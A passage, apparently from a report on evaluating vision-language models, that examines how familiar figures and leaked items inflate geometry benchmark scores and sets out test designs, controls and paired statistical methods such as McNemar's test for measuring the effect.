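The team also joined pairs of regular polygons along a shared side and gave the number of sides as *s*₁ + *s*₂ − 2. For a triangle and a hexagon, the formula gives seven, but the outline has only five sides. At each end of the shared side, the triangle's 60-degree corner and the hexagon's 120-degree corner form a straight line, so two pairs of sides merge. If the scoring followed the formula, a model that counted correctly got no credit. The answer for a counterfactual figure needs to be checked against the finished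 drawing as well as the rule that produced it.

### Familiar objects with unusual counts

Studies of everyday objects have found larger drops. *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Nguyen et al., 2026) tested five VLMs, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on pictures such as a dog with five legs, an Adidas-like logo with four stripes and a chessboard with an extra row. The models made no mistakes on a set of 66 unaltered images. On the main test, their accuracy averaged 17.05%, and they gave the usual answer 75.70% of the time. The accuracy figure includes optical illusions, half of them unaltered, with yes-or-no questions. Without the illusions, it is 11.4%. GPT-5, tested separately, scored 30.72% across all the tasks.

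One task, closer to mathematical diagrams, used grids in which the number of circles or tally marks followed a regular pattern except in one cell. Models gave the correct count for that cell only 22.44% of the time, and more than half of their wrong answers were the number that would have fit the pattern. The grids were new, so those answers must have come largely from the rest of the picture. A geometry diagram that looks symmetrical but isn't could mislead a model in the same way.

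*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 VLMs on 554 pairs of images. Each pair shows an ordinary subject and an edited version with a different number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. Average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the ordinary images to 49.5% on the edited ones. The models gave the usual count for 39.1% of the edited images and another wrong answer for 11.4%, so 77% of their errors matched the usual count. The questions had four options, so random errors would match it about a third of the time. The share was still 74% when the models answered without options.

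High accuracy on the ordinary images did not predict high accuracy on the edited ones. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on the ordinary images, at 96.9%, but fell to 47.5% on the edited ones, where the open model Gemma-4-31B scored 64.6%. The team turned off reasoning and limited responses to 128 tokens, so the results mostly reflect quick answers. They also left out the strongest commercial models.

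People found the edited images easy, scoring 98.9% on the ordinary pictures and 97.5% on the edited ones. These figures come from a majority vote of 25 people per image, which hides individual mistakes. In a separate study by Vo and colleagues, individuals given two seconds to view animals with an extra leg counted the legs correctly 93.75% of the time. With 0.2 seconds, they were correct 50% of the time, and more of their answers matched the usual number of legs.

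### Illusions with a matched control

A model may fail on an altered figure because it relies on memory or because it can't see the alteration. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li et al., 2026) introduced VI-Probe, which uses 27 classic optical illusions to separate these causes. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, for example, two equal circles look unequal because one has large circles around it and the other has small ones. Models often answer correctly that the two are equal. The altered version makes them different sizes, so the well-known answer becomes wrong.

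VI-Probe also includes controls without the surrounding circles. These require the same comparison but no longer look like a famous illusion. The team then computes an illusion multiplier,

*R* = drop in accuracy on the illusions ÷ drop in accuracy on the controls.

A value well above 1 suggests that the familiar pattern causes errors beyond those the model makes in an ordinary comparison. To get credit for an image, a model has to answer correctly both when asked if the two parts are the same and when asked if they are different. These are some of the results, with accuracy in percent:

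| Model | Original illusion | Altered illusion | Original control | Altered control | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7 | 4.5 | 96.6 | 52.2 | 1.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.5 | 20.9 | 92.1 | 50.2 | 1.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9 | 27.6 | 89.0 | 49.2 | 1.01 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65.2 | 17.8 | 91.7 | 23.8 | 0.70 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5 | 50.7 | 83.8 | 61.6 | 0.23 |

GPT-5's accuracy fell by 87 points when the illusions changed, but it also fell by 44 points on the controls, where there was no famous illusion to remember. Only about half of the drop is therefore specific to the illusions. Without the controls, a tester might attribute all of it to memory. Claude Opus 4.1 lost about 40 points in both conditions. Qwen2.5-VL-72B lost more on the controls, which suggests that it often couldn't detect the difference.

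Sun and colleagues therefore reject memorization as the only explanation. They attribute GPT-5's failures mainly to memory, those of the Qwen models to weak vision, and those of Claude Opus 4.1 to both. The multiplier is only a rough guide to these causes, because it can also be low when a model does badly on the original illusions. Qwen2.5-VL-3B has an *R* of 0.13, but it scored only 22.4% on the originals and so had little accuracy to lose. GPT-5's accuracy on the altered controls fell from about 70% to 25% as the alterations became stronger, which is puzzling because larger differences should be easier to see.

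### What happens inside the models

If a model gives the usual answer, the image encoder may have missed the unusual detail, or the language model may have received it and not used it. There is evidence for both.

The polygon study points to the encoder as a source of error. In LLaVA-OneVision, 99.1% of the embeddings most similar to a triangle's came from other triangles. For heptagons, the share was only 41.1%, and most of the rest came from hexagons and octagons. When the encoder doesn't clearly separate two shapes, the language model can't easily tell them apart.

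Vo and colleagues found the opposite for animals. They trained a simple classifier on the encoder output of a small version of LLaVA-OneVision, and it distinguished four-legged from five-legged animals with 95.26% accuracy. A classifier on the last layer of the language model still reached 89.08%. But the full model scored 49.71%, about what guessing would give, because it almost always answered "4". The model seems to have had the leg count available without using it. But the classifiers may have had an easier task than counting legs. An image generator added the fifth leg, so if the four-legged pictures weren't edited this way, the classifiers could have told the two apart by traces of the editing.

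In CounterCount, models seem to give the usual answer because they recognize the subject in the picture. Replacing a name such as "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, while blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised average accuracy on the edited images by 4.3 points. Alzahrani and colleagues also measured attention, the weight a model gives to different parts of its input. When Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly, it gave the relevant parts of the image 35.2% more attention than when it was wrong. Increasing this attention in 14 open models raised their accuracy by an average of 3.3 points, even with the best setting chosen for each model. Either too little attention explains only a small part of the problem, or this method corrects it poorly.

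Visual evidence can also override a model's knowledge. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) tested five models on pictures of objects in unusual colors, such as a blue strawberry. When asked what color they saw, the models usually answered correctly. But when asked what color a strawberry *usually* is, their accuracy fell from over 90% with normal pictures to between 17.7% and 55.7% with recolored ones, because they often answered "blue".

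Lietzow and colleagues traced answers giving the usual color to 2.5–4.8% of the attention heads, the components that move information between parts of the input. When they switched these heads off, 68–96% of the answers about usual colors changed to the color in the picture, while at most 7.5% of the answers about the visible color changed. They conclude that these models answer from the image by default and need extra processing to report stored knowledge.

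This conflicts with the leg-counting results less than it seems to. The analysis covered only cases in which a model answered both questions correctly, so it excluded those in which the model gave the usual color instead of the one in the picture. Color is also visible across a whole object, while counting legs requires finding each one. Models may rely more on the usual answer when the visual evidence is harder to extract. If so, they are more likely to give the usual answer after a small change to a crowded geometry diagram, or when shown an extra leg, than when shown a blue strawberry.

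### Remedies

A useful remedy should help with altered figures without making models worse on ordinary ones. The table gives changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Remedy | Models | Altered figures | Ordinary figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning that some images have unusual counts | 16 VLMs in CounterCount | +4.3 | Little change |
| Turning on reasoning | 4 VLMs in CounterCount | +3.8 | – |
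| Instruction to ignore prior knowledge | GPT-5 on size illusions | +64.0 | −84.3 |
| 16 examples with answers | Qwen3-VL-235B | +27.2 | +2.9 |
| 16 examples with answers | Qwen3-VL-32B | +15.1 | −1.6 |

The GPT-5 result shows why both columns matter. A model that answered "different" to every comparison would get all the altered illusions right and all the originals wrong. The instruction made GPT-5 answer "different" much more often, so the 64-point gain is weak evidence that it looked more carefully.

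*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), by Wang, Wu and colleagues, uses five tasks, including naming the shape of a traffic sign, such as a stop sign redrawn as a diamond. The team put examples of the same task in the prompt, where possible with equal numbers of ordinary and altered images. Because the examples can help without changing the model itself, the researchers argue that large models could already read the figures but gave too much weight to expectations. The examples also show that unusual answers are common in the test, which may lead a model to avoid the usual one. That could explain why Qwen3-VL-235B gained 29.4 points on altered animals in the leg-counting task but lost 6.3 on ordinary ones.

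Examples help some models much more than others. Vo and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 two examples, and its accuracy on altered animals rose from 9.5% to 25.3%. The same examples raised o4-mini's accuracy only from 0.2% to 1.8%, and its responses sometimes included doubts about the examples' labels. As reasoning got longer, accuracy rose to about 40% and then fell. The experiment didn't fix the length of the reasoning, so the longest attempts may simply have been on the hardest questions.

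For geometry, the most practical remedy may be to have the model read the labels first. Rudman and colleagues marked the sides of a heptagon with random letters and told GPT-4o to use them in its reasoning. Its accuracy in counting the sides rose from 7% to 93%. This shows only that GPT-4o could list the letters, since it didn't have to count unmarked sides. But mathematical diagrams usually have labels already, and a similar prompt helped on MathVerse problems that put most of their information in the figure. Across five models, average accuracy was 39.5% when the prompt asked for a direct answer, 41.5% with MathVerse's own reasoning prompt and 45.3% when the prompt told the models to read the labels and shapes first.

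### How far these results apply to benchmarks

Relying on the usual answer is often sensible. If one animal picture in a hundred shows an unusual number of legs, a model that always gives the usual number is right 99% of the time, while one that counts but miscounts in 5% of pictures is right only 95% of the time. The usual answer can also be a reasonable inference, since a cat with three visible legs probably has a fourth hidden behind them. CounterCount checked that the edited parts were clearly visible, but models still gave the usual count much more often when a part was missing (64–67%) than when there was an extra one (22–36%).

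A low score on counterfactual figures shows that success on ordinary figures is poor evidence of skill at reading figures. It does not measure how much the benchmark score is inflated. New problems of the ordinary kind would usually have the usual answers too, so a model that habitually gives those answers would still usually be right, and its score might not fall.

The drops for animals and logos also can't be applied directly to mathematics. Nearly every dog has four legs, but parallelograms have no usual perimeter, so a model can't answer the JKLM problem from general knowledge of parallelograms. A model is more likely to answer from habit when a standard layout usually has the same result. For instance, if a right triangle has sides labeled 3 and 4, a model may answer 5 for the third side even when the figure shows that 4 is the hypotenuse and the answer is √7.

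One advantage of geometry is that a counterfactual figure need not look strange. The circle with A on the short arc is a normal problem, and drawing software can produce it without the traces that an image generator may leave. A tester can also add a control like those in VI-Probe by asking which arc A lies on. A model that names the wrong arc has misread the figure, while one that names the right arc but still gives 50° for the angle has read the figure correctly but not used that information.

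## Designing a test that limits leakage and familiarity

Each control described so far leaves a model some way to gain points without reading the diagram, so a test builder has to combine several. The best time to plan them is before release, when no model has trained on the new figures and people who haven't seen the problems are easy to find.

### Building the test

1. Record the origin of every item. For parallelogram JKLM, the record would give the textbook, the date of first publication, the datasets that include the problem, and the split each one assigns it to. Numbering the distinct figures makes it easy to keep all questions about one figure in the same split.
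2. Write the facts symbolically. For JKLM, they are that JKLM is a parallelogram, ML = 4, LK = 7.2, JN = 6, and JN is perpendicular to ML. *GeoFM* (2025), a paper on generating geometry problems, converts such statements from FormalGeo's notation into a drawing language, and software then searches for a figure that fits them.
3. Remove text shortcuts. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Multimodal Geometry Datasets from Scratch and Enabling Visual Alignment*, delete from each question whatever the diagram already shows, such as intersections and marked equal lengths. Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *GeoGramBench*, also replaced multiple-choice options with open answers where they could. A run without figures then shows whether any shortcuts remain.
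4. Draw each problem at least twice from the same coordinates, once in textbook style and once in an unusual style. Keep the source figure for comparison.
5. Generate variants whose new values are as easy to calculate with as the old ones. Where the wording allows it, add a figure that changes the answer.
6. Have people solve the originals and the new versions, with a separate group for each.
7. Report accuracy on each version separately, and publish which items each model got right.

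Human testing can be inexpensive. *NoReGeo* (Abdullaeva, Vasiliuk et al., 2026) paid crowd workers about $1 for a page of ten simple geometry questions, and three people answered each question. At that rate, three answers to two versions of 926 problems would cost about $560. Multi-step problems take much longer, so a few thousand dollars is more realistic.

### What each control blocks

A model can gain points from a leaked item, a leaked figure, leaked text, a familiar kind of figure, or a text shortcut. The table shows what each control does about these five routes:

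| Control | Whole item leaked | Only figure leaked | Only text leaked | Familiar kind of figure | Text shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search training data | Finds close copies | Finds close copies | Finds close copies | Open | Open |
| Write new problems | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Open | Open |
| Remove redundant facts and options | Open | Open | Open | Open | Blocked |
| Redraw in an unusual style | Text still helps | Mostly blocked | Open | Style blocked, layout open | Open |
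| Use new values | Method still helps | Layout still helps | Method still helps | Open | Open |
| Add a figure that changes the answer but not the wording | Method still helps | Layout still helps | Method still helps | Usual answer blocked | Blocked |

The last control blocks text shortcuts only if a model must answer correctly for both figures to earn credit. The question is worded the same for both figures but has different answers, so the text alone cannot determine both answers.

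No single control removes every source of leakage or familiarity. Test designers who have to reuse old problems can remove redundant text, redraw the figures and change the values, but a model may still benefit from a remembered method or a familiar layout. Writing new problems removes the advantage of a remembered method, but the layouts may still be familiar.

The table can also help judge an existing benchmark. MATHLENS redraws its figures and removes redundant facts but keeps the old answers, so leaked text can still raise a score. DynaMath changes the values in most of its problems, but its figures usually look ordinary, so familiarity can still raise a score.

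### Testing whether a gap is real

Suppose that a builder tests one model on 926 problems, each with its original figure and a redrawn one. These results are invented:

| | Right with redrawn figure | Wrong with redrawn figure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with original figure | 417 | 139 | 556 |
| Wrong with original figure | 93 | 277 | 370 |
| Total | 510 | 416 | 926 |

The model solves 139 problems (15%) only with the original figure and 93 (10%) only with the redrawn one. Call these counts *b* and *c*, and let *n* be the number of problems. Then

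gap = (*b* − *c*) ÷ *n* = 46 ÷ 926 = 5.0 points

standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² ÷ *n*) ÷ *n* = 1.6 points.

If the builder treated the two scores as coming from unrelated sets of problems, the standard error would be 2.3 points. Pairing makes the estimate more precise because a hard problem tends to be hard with either figure, and that shared difficulty cancels out in the difference between the scores.

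McNemar's test uses only the 232 problems on which the two results differ. If changing the figure made no difference on average, each of these problems would be equally likely to fall into either group, like a coin toss. The test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 139 to 93. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, computes this probability exactly from the binomial distribution. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a common approximation:

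χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² ÷ (*b* + *c*) = 45² ÷ 232 = 8.7.

This corresponds to a probability of about 0.003, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, uses the exact version when fewer than 25 results differ and the approximation otherwise.

A significant result does not identify the cause of the gap, because familiarity, poor legibility and distorted proportions could all produce the same counts. The model's answers also vary from run to run, so some of the 232 differences would occur even if the figures were unchanged. Running the model twice on the original figures gives an estimate of how many.

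### Why item-level results matter

A reader who knows only that the model scored 60.0% and 55.1% can't run McNemar's test. All three of these invented results fit those scores:

| Right only with original | Right only with redrawn | Standard error of gap | Probability under McNemar's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 0 | 0.7 points | Below 0.001 |
| 139 | 93 | 1.6 points | 0.003 |
| 278 | 232 | 2.4 points | 0.046 |

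The gap is 5.0 points in every case, but the evidence for it ranges from overwhelming to borderline. When developers publish only overall accuracy, as *evalci* notes, others can only use unpaired tests. Publishing item-level results takes almost no effort. The Ukrainian grammar study released them for all 19 of its models, so anyone can recompute its tables without running a model again.

With item-level results, evaluators can also account for related questions. Ten variants of each of 926 seed questions give 9,260 answers, but a model tends to get variants of the same seed right or wrong together. If it always did, treating the answers as independent would make the standard error too small by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. Averaging the results for each seed before comparing versions is a simple way to correct for this.

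In a test of many models, some will show a gap by chance. The Bonferroni correction, a strict but simple rule, divides the usual 0.05 threshold by the number of models. With 20 models, the threshold becomes 0.0025, which the invented result of 0.003 would narrowly miss. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) uses a single statistical model to handle both related questions and comparisons among several models, and demonstrates it on six language models and 1,497 shared questions.

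### Synthetic figures and real ones

Figures drawn by software may be new to a model but unlike the figures it would be given in practice. Cho and colleagues note that synthetic diagrams often lack features of real ones, such as marks for parallel lines. They grade GeomVerse and VisOnlyQA, which both use synthetic diagrams, as passing on leakage but failing on realism.

The content can be unrepresentative too. The diagrams for the calculation problems that Lin and colleagues generated contain an average of 14 line segments but only 0.19 circles, so at least 81% have no circle. A test with that mix would provide little evidence of how well models solve the circle problems common in school exams. *Toward an Artificial General Teacher* (2026), which trains a model on computer-generated diagrams, lists handwritten sketches, photographs and low-quality scans as material its data doesn't cover.

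Cleaner replacement figures can also hide a familiarity effect. *GeoSDF* (2025), which presents a method for drawing geometry diagrams, replaced the figures in GeoQA's test set with new ones. The models tested had trained on GeoQA's original training set, so familiarity should have favored the old figures. Accuracy was instead slightly higher on the new ones, which the paper attributes to the poor quality of some originals. For example, if familiarity adds 4 points on the old figures and better legibility adds 5 on the new ones, accuracy will be 1 point lower on the old figures, and a tester might wrongly conclude that familiarity has no effect.

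To make the comparison fairer, a builder can count the marks, shading and labels in a sample of real figures and have the software add them at similar rates. Both sets can also use the same resolution and compression. The builder can then train a simple image classifier to tell source figures from textbook-style redrawings. If the classifier easily separates new examples, the two sets still differ in some visible way that could affect a VLM's score.

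### Answers that a model can measure

A model may be able to estimate a length from a figure drawn to scale instead of working it out. Suppose a tester removes the label 7.2 from side LK of parallelogram JKLM to see whether the model notices that the problem no longer has enough information. If the figure is to scale, LK still looks 1.8 times as long as ML, which is labeled 4. Any estimate of this ratio between 1.1 and 1.9 makes 22.4 the closest of the original options.

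Requiring an exact numerical answer makes it much less useful to estimate the answer by measuring the figure. Distorting the figure, as MATHLENS sometimes does, prevents solvers from finding the answer this way, but the new figure still has to preserve the order of the points and anything else the solver is supposed to read from it. Drawing each problem both to scale and out of scale lets the test's builder measure how much the scale affects scores.

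Some tests measure this ability on purpose. In *NoReGeo*, the points lie on a grid, and a numerical answer counts as correct if it differs from the true value by at most 0.5, which is one step of the grid in the figures. Researchers should report results from such tests separately from results on problems that require a calculation from labeled values.

### Answers hidden in the figure's code

The program that draws a figure can reveal the answer too. GeoGramBench, a set of 500 geometry problems for language models, gives drawing code in place of an image. Luo and colleagues, who created it, call a leak direct if the answer appears in the code, for example as a coordinate, and indirect if a model can compute it from the code.

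One problem asks for the length of side AD in rectangle ABCD, given that M is the midpoint of AD and triangle AMC has an area of 12. The answer is 8, and the original code put A at (0, 0) and D at (0, 8). The team halved all the coordinates, which moved D to (0, 4).

Uniform scaling removes the direct leak but leaves an indirect one. In the new coordinates, the triangle has an area of 3, a quarter of the stated 12, so the true lengths must be twice those in the code. A model can therefore multiply 4 by 2 to get 8 without using the other condition in the problem. Because uniform scaling preserves proportions, it can't protect a problem that states one measurement and asks for another.

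In another example, the answer is a ratio of 3. The team moved some points so that the coordinates give 4. This stops a model from reading the answer off the figure, but the figure no longer matches the conditions in the question.

Some leaks may also remain in the finished benchmark. The team reports finding many leaks in MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but later added 42 of its problems and 5 from the AIME unchanged, citing their high quality.

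Image-based tests are less exposed to leakage, but the risk grows when models can open files and run programs. An SVG image, for example, stores its coordinates as text. Test designers can avoid this by giving models a PNG without metadata and making sure they can't access the drawing code during the test.

### Screening can make a test easier

Test builders have to remove unreadable figures, but this can also remove the hardest problems. In MATHLENS, 44% of the candidates failed manual screening. Builders can check for this by testing models on the *source* figures of the accepted and rejected problems. If accuracy is much higher on the accepted ones, screening has selected easier problems, and the results may not apply to the full set.

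Screening figures with a model can also introduce bias, because the model is likely to remove figures it can't read. Lin and colleagues filtered images with Qwen3-VL-32B and then tested smaller Qwen models, which may share its weaknesses. The filter rejected only 423 of the 18,599 figures that reached it, so the effect on their results is probably small. A stricter filter could favor one company's models. Screening with several companies' models or with human reviewers would reduce that risk.

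### When models train on the generator

After a builder publishes a generator, developers can use it to produce unlimited training data. New random values still guard against memorized answers, but the model may have trained on thousands of versions of the same problem with other values. Withholding some seed questions only partly helps, because a model can still learn the generator's style, wording and most common methods from the published ones.

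Lin and colleagues trained models on GeoCode, their set of about 18,000 generated problems, and tested them on problems from withheld seeds. They also tested them on public benchmarks, using only the plane geometry problems from benchmarks that cover other subjects. These are the results for Qwen3-VL after supervised fine-tuning. The last column gives the improvement as a share of the errors the model made before training.

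| Test | Before | After | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoCode, withheld seeds | 17.9% | 26.5% | 10% |
| Geometry3K | 58.6% | 60.1% | 4% |
| MathVerse | 63.3% | 65.1% | 5% |
| MathVista | 83.2% | 84.5% | 7% |
| GeoQA | 83.2% | 84.2% | 6% |
| OlympiadBench | 45.8% | 57.3% | 21% |

The model gained many more percentage points on GeoCode than on four of the five public tests, but it also had far more room to improve on GeoCode. The differences are smaller when gains are measured as the share of errors eliminated. The large gain on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, also suggests that the model learned something useful beyond patterns specific to the generator.

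Qwen2.5-VL's results are clearer evidence of an advantage specific to GeoCode. It gained 8.6 points on the withheld seeds and improved on four of the five public tests, but lost 3.4 points on MathVista. Reinforcement learning then raised both models' scores on the withheld seeds further, to 37.7% for Qwen3-VL and 20.5% for Qwen2.5-VL. The public-test results are for the models before reinforcement learning, so they don't show how much of the later gain would carry over to those tests.

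Training on a benchmark's own problems does not always help much. When Luo and colleagues added 300 GeoGramBench problems to a model's fine-tuning data, its accuracy on 200 others rose from 38.2% to 41.8%. The first 100 problems produced most of that gain.

#### Withholding a drawing style

*NoReGeo* shows how strongly an image encoder can specialize in one way of drawing. Abdullaeva and colleagues trained an encoder and a simple classifier on complete figures to answer eight kinds of yes-or-no question, such as whether two lines are parallel. The system was right on 97.4% of new complete figures but only 58.6% of figures that showed the points without the lines, where guessing would give about 50%.

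The points-only figures are also harder. A system trained on them reached 83.9%, so difficulty could account for about 13.5 percentage points of the 38.8-point drop. The other 25.3 disappeared with training on the new style, so unfamiliarity probably caused them. The effect in an ordinary benchmark may be much smaller, because removing every line is a much bigger change than using a new font or line width, and this system is far simpler than a current VLM.

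#### Withholding a problem type

Withholding whole problem types from training is a stronger test of general skill. For *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) built 40 problem generators and used them to train the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning. All the problems are in text, so the results apply to reasoning but not to reading diagrams.

After training on easier geometry problems, the model gained 31 points on new problems of the same type and difficulty, but only 8 on harder ones. For logic puzzles, the corresponding gains were 61 and 53 points. Training on two skills separately did not reliably help with problems that combined them. Accuracy stayed near zero in most cases on problems that looked familiar but required a new strategy.

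These results suggest that a high score on new values, or even on withheld seeds, can greatly overstate how well a model handles unfamiliar types. But many of the withheld problems were also harder, so the smaller gains don't measure unfamiliarity alone. Test builders should match the types by human accuracy and solution length before comparing them.

#### Combining the withheld parts

A builder who wants to publish a generator could divide the test into four parts:

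| Part of the test | Seed questions | Drawing style | Problem types |
|---|---|---|---|
| New values | Published | Published | Published |
| New seeds | Withheld | Published | Published |
| New style | Withheld | Withheld | Published |
| New types | Withheld | Published | Withheld |

Comparing new values with new seeds shows how much a model benefits from practice on the published questions. Comparing new seeds with new style on the same problems shows the effect of the drawing style. Comparing new seeds with new types shows how far skill carries over to other kinds of problems.

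The parts will never be exactly equal in difficulty, so the builder should also test several models released before the generator. As with contests from different years, subtracting the earlier models' drop in score between the parts from a later model's drop gives a rough estimate of the later model's advantage on the published types. Some of that advantage may be real skill, since a model that practices a type of problem learns mathematics as well as the generator's patterns.
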